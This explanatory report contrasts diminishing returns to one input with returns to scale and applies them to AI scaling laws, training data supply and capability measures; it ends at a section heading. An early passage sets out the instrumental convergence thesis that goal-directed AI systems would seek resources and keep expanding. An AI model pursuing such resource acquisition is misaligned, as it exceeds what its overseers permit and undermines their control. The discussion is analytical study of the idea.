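# Diminishing returns to one input and returns to scaling all inputs together

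## Two kinds of returns, to one input and to all inputs

Economists use "returns" to mean either the gain in output from adding more of one input, such as labour, while the others stay fixed, or the gain from adding more of every input together. The gain from one input usually shrinks as more of it is added. The gain from adding more of every input may shrink, hold steady or grow, even when the gain from each input alone shrinks.

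The distinction matters in a dispute about artificial intelligence. People often say that an AI would gain little from ever more compute, the calculation done by computer chips. The usual reply is that a capable AI could also acquire data, energy, equipment and labour. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes an essay in which Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the doubt in economic terms. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots helps very little. Amodei proposed asking in the same way what limits the marginal returns to intelligence. *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) makes the argument formally. Because intelligence and physical capabilities complement each other, it argues, the returns to intelligence level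 off however fast AI grows. Both versions depend on some other input staying scarce, since an air force that got more planes could use more pilots again.

The economics blog Noahpinion reports a different doubt from the AI researcher François Chollet, who conjectured that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound. On this view, improving intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. Even if that is right, a bound on the ratio does not by itself limit output, which also depends on how much there is to convert.

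The reply about acquiring everything draws on a claim about what goal-directed systems would do. The computer scientist Omohundro (2009), in the 2008 *AGI-08 Talk*, named space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) as resources that help with almost any goal, and concluded that AI systems would seek them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gave the example of a chess-playing robot, which would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the general form of the claim as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims, including acquiring resources, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom added that expansion might continue even under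 "steeply declining returns", provided that the cost of further resources kept falling too. The theory of production addresses the separate question of how much output those resources would bring.

### The basic terms

A *production function* is a rule that gives the most output obtainable from each combination of inputs. It describes what the technology allows, so a producer who wastes inputs gets less than this maximum.

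An input's *marginal product* is the extra output from one more unit of it when all other inputs stay fixed. *Diminishing returns* means that this marginal product falls as more of the input is added to fixed amounts of the others. Total output can keep rising even as the marginal product falls.

*Returns to scale* describe how output responds when all inputs grow by the same factor. If doubling every input doubles output, returns to scale are constant. They are increasing if output more than doubles and decreasing if it less than doubles. Although "diminishing" and "decreasing" mean the same thing in ordinary speech, in this report diminishing returns always concern one input, and decreasing returns to scale concern all of them.

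### Farming on fixed land

The idea of diminishing returns came from agriculture, where land was the obvious fixed input. The French administrator and economist Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot set it out in 1767, in comments on a prize essay. Argemí (2002), in *Agriculture, Agronomy, and Political Economy*, quotes Turgot's warning that one can never assume that "double advances will give a double product", with "advances" meaning what the farmer spends on the crop.

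Cannan (1892), in *The Origin of the Law of Diminishing Returns, 1813-15*, translated a fuller passage in which Turgot compared the soil to a spring loaded with equal weights, one after another. The spring may hardly move under the first weight, then bends noticeably, then stiffens. Similarly, seed thrown on fertile but unprepared ground is almost wasted, while a second and third tilling might multiply the crop fourfold or even tenfold. Past a certain point, each further outlay adds less, until at last it adds nothing. Returns to one input can therefore rise before the eventual fall that the law describes, though short statements of the law tend to omit this.

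English economists arrived at the principle independently, half a century later. Cannan traces their version to the Napoleonic Wars. The price of wheat rose from an average of 45 shillings a quarter (eight bushels) in the 1770s to just over 99 shillings in 1810–14, and farmers responded by ploughing up poor land and working good land harder. In 1815 Edward West wrote that each equal addition of work in agriculture brings a smaller return than the last. He thought manufacturing was exempt because equal work would always make an equal quantity of goods.

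In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), David Ricardo imagined a tenant who spends £1,000 on a piece of land and harvests 100 quarters of wheat. A second £1,000 on the same land adds 85 quarters, and a third adds 75. Three times the capital has produced 260 quarters, 2.6 times the original crop. Ricardo said that this depends on good land being scarce. If it were far more abundant than a growing population needed, rent would never rise, because rent comes from employing more labour for a proportionally smaller return. A tenant who could spend the extra £2,000 working two more farms of the same quality would harvest 300 quarters. This is an early form of the general argument that copying a whole operation multiplies its output in proportion.

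In another of Ricardo's examples, three grades of land yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters for equal amounts of capital and labour, so a country that extends its farming gets less from each new tract. The return falls even though land, labour and capital all increase. This is not evidence of decreasing returns to scale, because the added land is worse, and a test of returns to scale requires inputs of unchanged quality.

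Argemí notes that economists extended the law from land to every productive activity only later, with the neoclassical school. In that general form, any input can be the fixed one, as land was for Ricardo.

### One function with both properties

The two kinds of returns are easiest to compare in a formula. The mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas made one simple form famous in 1928. A *Cobb–Douglas* production function raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. An illustrative version for an AI operation might be

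output = C^0.3 · D^0.3 · E^0.2 · T^0.2

where C is compute, D is data, E is energy and T is time. Each exponent gives roughly the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1 percent. The exponents here are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not measurements.

Suppose compute grows by a factor of 1,024, which is ten doublings, and nothing else changes. Output grows by a factor of 1,024^0.3 = 2^3 = 8. Returns to compute diminish severely over this range. The marginal product of compute in this function is 0.3 times output divided by compute, so it falls to 8/1,024, or 1/128, of its original value.

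Now let the other inputs grow by the same factor, one after another.

| Inputs multiplied by 1,024 | Output multiplied by | Marginal product of compute, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 8 | 1/128 |
| Compute and data | 64 | 1/16 |
| Compute, data and energy | 256 | 1/4 |
| All four | 1,024 | 1 |

When all four inputs are 1,024 times larger, output is also 1,024 times larger, so returns to scale are constant. An extra unit of compute then adds exactly as much output as it did at the start. The technology is the same in the top and bottom rows. Extra compute adds less output in the top row because data, energy and time are scarce relative to it, and it adds more as those inputs increase too.

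In a function of this kind, an input has diminishing returns whenever its own exponent is below 1, while returns to scale depend on the sum of the exponents. If the exponents on energy and time rise to 0.3 each, the sum becomes 1.2, and multiplying every input by 1,024 multiplies output by 4,096. If they fall to 0.1 each, the sum becomes 0.8, and the same expansion multiplies output by only 256. In all three cases, multiplying compute alone by 1,024 still multiplies output by 8 and reduces compute's marginal product to 1/128 of its initial value. An experimenter who varied only compute therefore could not tell the three technologies apart, but measuring the exponents of all four inputs would distinguish them.

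Diminishing returns also do not determine how fast output grows over time. Thomas Malthus had argued that the yearly additions to a country's produce must shrink as cultivation spread. Cannan replied that the law describes the return to a given extra quantity of labour, and that the yearly addition also depends on how many more workers there are. In the example, doubling compute every year would raise output by about 23 percent a year indefinitely, even with the other three inputs fixed. However, each doubling requires adding as much compute as had already been accumulated.

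This endless growth comes from the multiplicative form, in which extra compute can always partly make up for a shortage of data, energy or time. If inputs were harder to substitute for one another (an elasticity of substitution below 1), a fixed input would cap output.

An agent free to choose among inputs would divide its resources among them rather than put everything into compute. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", a system should make the marginal contribution of each use equal, since otherwise it could gain by moving resources from a less productive use to a more productive one. Where inputs have prices, the equivalent rule is that the last pound spent on each should add the same output. The result is a *balanced bundle*, which combines inputs in the proportions that produce a given output most cheaply. If each of the four inputs had a fixed price, the balanced bundle here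 would use 30 percent of the budget for compute, 30 percent for data and 20 percent each for energy and time.

Starting from the balanced bundle, an agent could reach 8 times the output by buying 8 times as much of every input, at 8 times the cost. Reaching it by adding only compute would take 1,024 times the compute and about 308 times the original budget. The balanced bundle keeps the same proportions at every size in this example because of the formula used and because prices are fixed. If energy became more expensive as the operation grew, the cheapest way to expand would be to increase energy use more slowly than the other inputs.

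### Technology and cost, short run and long run

Returns to scale describe how output changes when a producer scales all inputs by the same factor, which depends on technology. A producer has *economies of scale* when its average cost per unit falls as output grows. The two go together in simple cases. For example, with constant returns to scale and fixed input prices, 1,024 times the output costs 1,024 times as much, so the average cost doesn't change.

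When a buyer is large enough to affect input prices, average cost can rise even under constant returns to scale, or fall under decreasing returns. With constant returns, if buying 1,024 times as much of every input doubled its price, total cost would be 2,048 times as high and each unit of output would cost twice as much. Bulk discounts have the opposite effect. In the version of the function whose exponents sum to 0.8, 1,024 times the inputs yield 256 times the output, so average cost would quadruple at fixed prices, but a discount of more than three quarters on every input would bring it below its starting level. A claim that an AI could expand "without diminishing returns" might therefore be correct about the technology even if each dollar bought less output as the AI expanded.

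Economists also distinguish the *short run*, when the quantity of at least one input (a *fixed factor*) cannot be increased, from the *long run*, when all inputs can change. Diminishing returns mainly concern the short run, and returns to scale the long run. The length of the short run depends on the inputs, because a firm may be able to add workers long before it can finish a new building.

Elapsed time is hard to fit into this scheme because an AI with a deadline might obtain any amount of compute, data and energy and still have no more days than anyone else. The third row of the table shows this case, where a 1,024-fold increase in every input except time multiplies output by 256. An observer who didn't count time as an input would mistake this for decreasing returns to scale. The same mistake is possible with any uncounted input, such as a manager's attention, so when returns to scale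 appear to be decreasing, it is worth checking whether every input grew.

### Inputs and output in AI models

A few terms describe how these ideas apply to language models, the AI systems that produce text. A model's *parameters* are the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds. *Tokens* are the words and word fragments that a computer divides text into, and they are the usual unit for measuring data. *Training* adjusts the parameters, typically by having the model predict the next token in a great deal of text and correcting its errors. *Inference* is running a trained model to do work. The computation used for these two stages is called *training compute* and *inference compute*. *Loss* is the model's average error in predicting text, so a lower loss is better.

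Loss is a much less natural measure of output than wheat. Two harvests of 100 quarters make 200, but reductions in prediction error can't be added up in a comparable way, and the choice of how to measure output can change whether returns are diminishing, constant or increasing. Suppose that the value of an AI's work rose with the square of output in the four-input example. Using 1,024 times as much compute alone would then multiply value by 64, while using 1,024 times as much of all four inputs would multiply it by more than a million. Compute alone would still have diminishing returns, with its marginal product falling to 1/16 of its original level, but returns to scale would be increasing instead of constant. A curve that plots loss against compute shows how prediction error responds to one input. Working out how much useful work that input produces also requires knowing how the value of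 the model's work depends on prediction error.

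## More compute with the same data

The best-known formula linking a language model's loss to its inputs comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They then fitted a *scaling law* to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

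L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because the preceding words rarely determine the next one. A/N^α is the extra loss from having limited parameters, since even a perfectly trained model of finite size cannot represent every pattern in language. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited sample of text. The last two terms are the *reducible loss*, the part that more parameters and data could remove.

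Training takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, so compute enters the formula only through N and D. A developer with more compute but no more text can either train a larger model or train on the same text again. The formula covers only the first option, because it assumes that a model sees each token once.

### The floor under a fixed amount of text

If D stays fixed while N grows without limit, A/N^α shrinks towards zero and B/D^β does not change, so the loss approaches E + B/D^β but never falls below it. In the Cobb–Douglas example, extra compute could always make up for some of the missing data. Here the loss due to limited model size and the loss due to limited data are separate terms in a sum, so reducing one does not reduce the other.

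The constants published in 2022 were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With 10^12 tokens, the data term is about 0.18, so the floor is about 1.87. A model with 10^10 parameters has a loss of about 2.03, and one with 10^12 parameters has a loss of about 1.90. Multiplying the compute by 100 thus lowers the loss by about 0.13, and making the model even larger could lower it by at most about 0.03 more.

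These losses are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the *perplexity*, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a predictor just as uncertain. In the example, perplexity falls from 7.6 to 6.7, where the floor is 6.5.

The 2022 constants are now mainly of historical interest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the formula with those constants fitted them poorly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants had made the fit worse. The paper's estimates are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

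| Parameters, with 10^12 tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 6 × 10^22 | 2.03 | 2.06 |
| 10^11 | 6 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10^12 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.90 | 1.93 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.87 | 1.90 |

The correction barely changes the shape of the curve, since each tenfold increase in parameters still reduces loss by a little less than half as much as the one before. But the corrected data term is only about 0.09, half the original figure, so unlimited text would reduce loss much less than the 2022 constants implied.

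The bottom rows of the table are also extrapolations, since a model with 10^12 parameters is about 60 times larger than any in the original experiments. The additive form is an approximation. *Skaling* (2026) tested a formula in which model size and data interact, and that formula predicted losses more accurately than the additive one in most comparisons.

### Repeating the same text

One pass over the training text is an *epoch*. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure how much additional epochs help. The first few helped almost as much as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion unique tokens.

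The value of later passes declined, which they described by replacing D with a smaller quantity of *effective data*:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. On this formula, 4 passes are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times. With the 2022 constants, endless repetition of 10^12 tokens would lower the floor from 1.87 to about 1.77. Compute can therefore substitute for data up to a point. With 100 million unique tokens, however, the lowest loss required 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes as the best single-pass model, and about 7,000 times the compute.

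A curve of this kind can flatten but cannot turn upwards, whereas in practice too much repetition makes a model worse. The model starts to memorise its training text and becomes less accurate on text it has not seen, which is known as *overfitting*. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this but left it out of their formula. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues included it in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026). They trained models of nine sizes, from 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on eight amounts of unique text, from 50 million to 6 billion tokens, with up to 16 passes over the text.

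In their formula, repeated tokens count fully towards D, but repetition also adds a penalty to the loss. The simplest version of the penalty is P·R·N/U, where P is a constant, so it grows with the number of repeats (R) and the size of the model (N), and shrinks as the amount of unique text (U) increases. Among the runs with repeated data, this version accounted for 95 percent of the variation in loss, against 58 percent for the effective-data formula. A more flexible version, in which each further pass adds a larger penalty than the last, fitted better still. For a model of 250 million parameters making eight passes over 200 million tokens, the penalty was about 0.135 nats, roughly the amount by which the hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss in the earlier example.

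They also trained the best model for a given budget according to each formula. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the effective-data formula gave a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes, which reached a perplexity of 19.3. The penalty formula gave a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes, which reached 17.7.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repetition by comparing each run with models of the same size trained on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. In about a quarter of the possible comparisons, a model trained on repeated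 text ended up worse than one trained on the same text once.

Their results also show how much compute is worth using on a fixed amount of text. With 500 million unique tokens, predicted loss was lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes through the data, and any further compute raised it. With 1 billion tokens, it was lowest at 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes. Doubling the text therefore raised the amount of compute worth using almost fourfold. As in the four-input example, adding data restored some of compute's lost marginal product.

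Developers can leave compute idle if using it would make a model worse, so the production function never falls as compute increases. A loss that rises with compute is evidence about one training method, and Chai and Xiong used only one. A better method might make use of the extra compute.

### Better methods and a lower floor

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With standard methods, their lowest loss was 3.75. Making the model ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

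They first strengthened *regularisation*, the measures that restrain overfitting. The main one was weight decay, which steadily pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. The best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual setting. Loss then fell smoothly as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Lovelace and colleagues similarly found that raising weight decay to ten times the standard setting cut their overfitting penalty by about 70 percent, although it made models worse when they saw each token only once.

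Kim and colleagues then tried *ensembling*, or training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. Each model starts from different random parameters and is trained on the text in a different order, so it tends to learn different patterns and make different mistakes. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Increasing both the size and the number of models lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. The standard method would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match that.

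The figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The largest ensemble actually trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and it gave the same improvement as 3.75 times as much text.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule, developed with 100 million tokens, for dividing a compute budget between larger models, more passes and more ensemble members. The earlier recipe, based on that of Lovelace and colleagues, reached its lowest loss of 3.35 at 10^19 FLOP and then got worse with more compute, partly because it used the same weight decay at every scale. Baron and colleagues adjusted weight decay and learning rate (the size of each correction during training) to the model, the text and the number of passes. With these adjustments and ensembling, they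 reached a loss of 3.27 at 10^19 FLOP and just under 3.20 at 10^20. At large budgets, their rule kept model size and the number of passes nearly constant and put most of the extra compute into more ensemble members.

Ensembling also has diminishing returns. More compute keeps helping, but the total gain is limited. Baron and colleagues fitted a formula in which the gain from M models is a fixed maximum multiplied by (1 − 1/M)^μ. If μ is 1, as a simple argument about averaging suggests, two models achieve half of the maximum gain and ten achieve nine tenths.

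The remaining limit comes from the data. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and estimated that, with unlimited text, the loss under all three of their methods would approach a value between 1.89 and 1.96. With 200 million tokens and unlimited compute, even their best method would only reach a loss of 3.17. Their results suggest that using a better method is like multiplying the amount of text by a constant, which lowers the minimum loss at every dataset size but does not remove the limit. It is uncertain whether the same multiple holds for commercial training sets, which have trillions of tokens, thousands of times more than these experiments used.

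### The supply of text

How soon the floor matters depends on how much text there is. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and the value of repetition, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. In the accompanying summary from June 2024, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues expected language models to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued, or earlier if developers trained models on much more text than their size called for.

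*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts typical training sets at 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens. It estimates that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, probably holds more than 100 trillion before filtering for quality.

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text increases by about 3 percent a year, while the compute used in the main stage of training grows fourfold. If developers use that compute to increase model size and text in equal proportion, they need twice as much text each year. At that pace, a method that got the same results from a fifth of the text would postpone a shortage of text by a little over two years.

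Books add relatively little. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), a collection of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, contains 242 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole stock. The Chinese trade publication TMTPost reported in July 2026 that AI companies were buying used books in orders of up to a million (*AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, "AI companies are buying up old books in bulk"). A million books of the Harvard collection's average length would supply about 250 billion tokens, though they may still be worth having for their quality or subject matter.

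Text can also be scarce in one language or period even when the global total is large. According to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content, and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets for AI. Polish from before 1918 is a more extreme case, a fixed factor in economic terms, because nobody can write any more of it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) collected 3.1 billion words of it, and that amount determined how large a model was worth training. Its model with 349 million parameters was trained on two passes through the text, which had about 19 unique tokens per parameter.

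If developers could use all 300 trillion tokens once, the lowest reachable loss would be about 1.73 under the 2022 constants, 0.04 above that of an ideal predictor. Under the corrected constants, the gap would be 0.01. The exact figures are unreliable because they extrapolate to 600 times more text than the largest original experiment used. But they suggest that developers who ran out of new general web text could still get close to the ideal predictor's loss. How much the remaining gap matters depends on what a slightly better predictor can do.

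Text written by AI could in principle add to the supply of training data. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) reports that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation. But training on this text without care can do harm. When models learn repeatedly from the output of earlier models, rare patterns disappear and the text drifts towards the average. *Model Collapse* (The AI Downside, 2026) traces this effect to experiments published in *Nature* in 2024.

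Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing generated text with the original. They had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on both. The new model did better than the first and matched the loss of 3.43 they had estimated as the limit for single models of any size. The first model had learned only from the original 200 million tokens, so its text added no new information about the world. The extra compute let the new model learn more from the same data, but its loss was still well above the 3.17 they estimated for unlimited ensembles.

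Reinforcement learning relies less on human-written text. A model attempts tasks, a checker such as a set of software tests scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Given suitable tasks and a reliable way to score them, compute can generate useful training material without new human writing. Scaling laws for text prediction cannot show how far this relieves the data shortage, because they measure how well a model predicts human writing rather than how well it performs tasks.

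## More compute, parameters and data together

With a fixed amount of text, extra compute can lower the loss only to a certain floor. A developer who collects more text as the compute budget grows can keep both parts of the reducible loss falling. How fast they fall depends on how the developer divides each budget between a larger model and more tokens.

### Dividing a compute budget

Training compute is C = 6ND, so once a developer with a given budget has chosen N, D must be C/(6N). The reducible loss then becomes

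A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger model lowers the first term but leaves compute for fewer tokens, which raises the second. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

Raising N by 1 percent lowers the model-size term by about α percent, and the matching cut in D raises the data term by about β percent. At the best split, the fall in the first term equals the rise in the second. This is the first section's rule for a balanced bundle, applied to parameters and tokens.

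Combining the condition with C = 6ND shows how the best choices grow with the budget:

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

The condition also keeps the two loss terms in a constant ratio, so they shrink at the same rate. Substituting the best N into the first term gives that rate, which Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, writes as a law in compute alone:

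L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The exponent αβ/(α+β) is smaller than either α or β, because each increase in compute has to cover both more parameters and more tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated how the best N grows with compute in three ways and got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. The corrected constants give 0.51. Parameters and tokens should therefore each grow roughly as the square root of compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters scales as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), which is nearly constant when α and β are close. Over a millionfold increase in compute, this ratio would almost quadruple under the 2022 constants and fall by about 30 percent under the corrected ones.

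Doubling both parameters and tokens quadruples compute, so compute has to grow faster than either of them. If a developer only doubled compute and text, the extra compute would be just enough to train a model of the same size on the extra text. Repeating this would shrink the data term towards zero but leave the model-size term unchanged, so the loss would approach a new floor at E + A/N^α. To keep both terms falling, a developer has to increase compute roughly as the square of the amount of text.

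Developers once got this balance wrong. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", a 2020 OpenAI paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. This advice was wrong partly because the experiments used the same learning-rate schedule for every length of training, which made shorter runs perform worse than they could have. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent.

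### The same compute with more text

The largest example in the previous section, with 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The first four rows below use that much compute. The last row is the floor for a single pass over 10^12 tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 10^12 | 1.903 | 1.935 |
| 2.4 × 10^11 | 4.2 × 10^12 | 1.865 | 1.921 |
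| 10^11 | 10^13 | 1.858 | 1.926 |
| 10^10 | 10^14 | 1.901 | 1.993 |
| No limit | 10^12 | 1.869 | 1.902 |

Under the 2022 constants, a model with 10^11 parameters trained on 10^13 tokens is close to the best possible for this budget. Its loss of about 1.86 is below the fixed-data floor. Going further in the same direction, to a tiny model trained on 10^14 tokens, loses almost all of the gain.

The result is weaker with the corrected constants, which make text less of a constraint. The best split is therefore about 240 billion parameters with 17 tokens per parameter, and its loss of 1.921 is still above the floor of 1.902. A balanced run would need about three times the compute to get below that floor. Under either set of constants, adding text eventually lets a developer pass a limit that compute alone cannot, but how soon depends on the fit.

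These splits minimise training loss, but they don't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter is the best choice only for training loss at a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use of a model often train a smaller one on far more text, because inference compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. In the table's last column, the model with 10^11 parameters has a loss only 0.005 higher than the best split, with less than half the parameters.

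### The cost of halving reducible loss

Increasing parameters and data together removes the floor that a fixed amount of text sets on loss, but lowering the loss still takes much more compute. With the 2022 constants, reducible loss falls as C^−0.154, where C is compute. Halving it means halving both the parameter term and the data term, which takes 7.7 times the parameters and 11.9 times the tokens, or about 91 times the compute. With the corrected constants, reducible loss falls as C^−0.178, and halving it takes 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the tokens, or about 49 times the compute.

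Text could become scarce again after a few such steps. Starting from the best split under the corrected constants, which uses 4.2 trillion tokens, the first halving needs about 28 trillion tokens and the second about 184 trillion. A third would need more than 1,200 trillion, about four times the estimated stock of public human-written text.

Even one halving requires a long extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the same formula to the smaller runs in the 2022 data and used it to predict larger ones, the largest with 50 times the compute of any run in the fit. The formula had described the full dataset well, but it predicted the larger runs poorly, and its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

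Better methods could change the exponents as well as the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues cite theoretical results for simpler cases in which α and β would each be 1/2, and they urge researchers to raise both. If both were 1/2, halving reducible loss would take 16 times the compute.

### How the measure of output changes the returns

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that scaling is remarkably inefficient. Using the 2020 scaling laws, which include no minimum loss, Ord defined accuracy as the reciprocal of total loss and found that it rose only as the twentieth root of compute. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much compute. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it required grew as the twentieth power of the desired result.

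Ord's figure of a million is far higher than 91 or 49 mainly because it is for halving total loss instead of reducible loss. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, no amount of compute could halve a total loss of 1.86, because an ideal predictor would still have a loss of 1.69.

Choosing another scale can reverse the conclusion. Let Q be the reciprocal of reducible loss, so a higher Q means a better model. Under the 2022 constants, doubling compute along the balanced path raises Q by about 11 percent, and each further unit of compute adds less to Q than the one before. If each model's score is Q^10 instead, doubling compute nearly triples the score, and each further unit adds more than the one before. Both scales rank models in the same order. Choosing between them requires a link to a quantity people value in its own right, such as money or hours of work.

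Ord recognised that if revenue rises steeply with technical quality, the financial return to a larger training run could grow more than in proportion to its cost. That would help explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can.

OpenAI's figures suggest that a small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in ability. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures each model's loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen by less than a quarter, to about 0.76, when the company's models began resolving open problems in mathematics.

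Results look very different when measured by task length. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By the time of the report, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

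On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best models have instead improved linearly. Epoch AI puts the increase at 14 points a year since September 2024. The two trends are compatible because the logarithm of a quantity that doubles at regular intervals rises linearly. Whether AI progress looks steady or explosive therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

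Time horizons have a clearer meaning than loss, because employers pay for hours of skilled work, but a doubled horizon doesn't necessarily mean doubled ability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If hours measured ability directly, Opus 4.6 would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few very long tasks and many of their human completion times were guesses.

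Results on checkable tasks may also carry over poorly to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates based on METR's results with the length of tasks that AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This casts doubt on the level of the horizons, and because Naam found that the gap was growing, also on how fast they are rising in real work.

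Loss has its own weaknesses as a measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use perplexity, which rises and falls with loss, to set common limits on their models until they can monitor those models better. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but raised three objections to basing a limit on it.

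The most relevant objection here is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after the main stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit"), reports that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. Kaplan also argued that a company could make its loss figures look worse without weakening its models, and that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be riskier.

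Some uses of "diminishing returns" in AI don't refer to any of these scales. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* suggests that the phrase really means doing worse than the known power laws predict. By that definition, a model that matches the predictions exactly does not show diminishing returns, though it can still need 49 or 91 times the compute to halve its reducible loss.

### Separating scale from better methods

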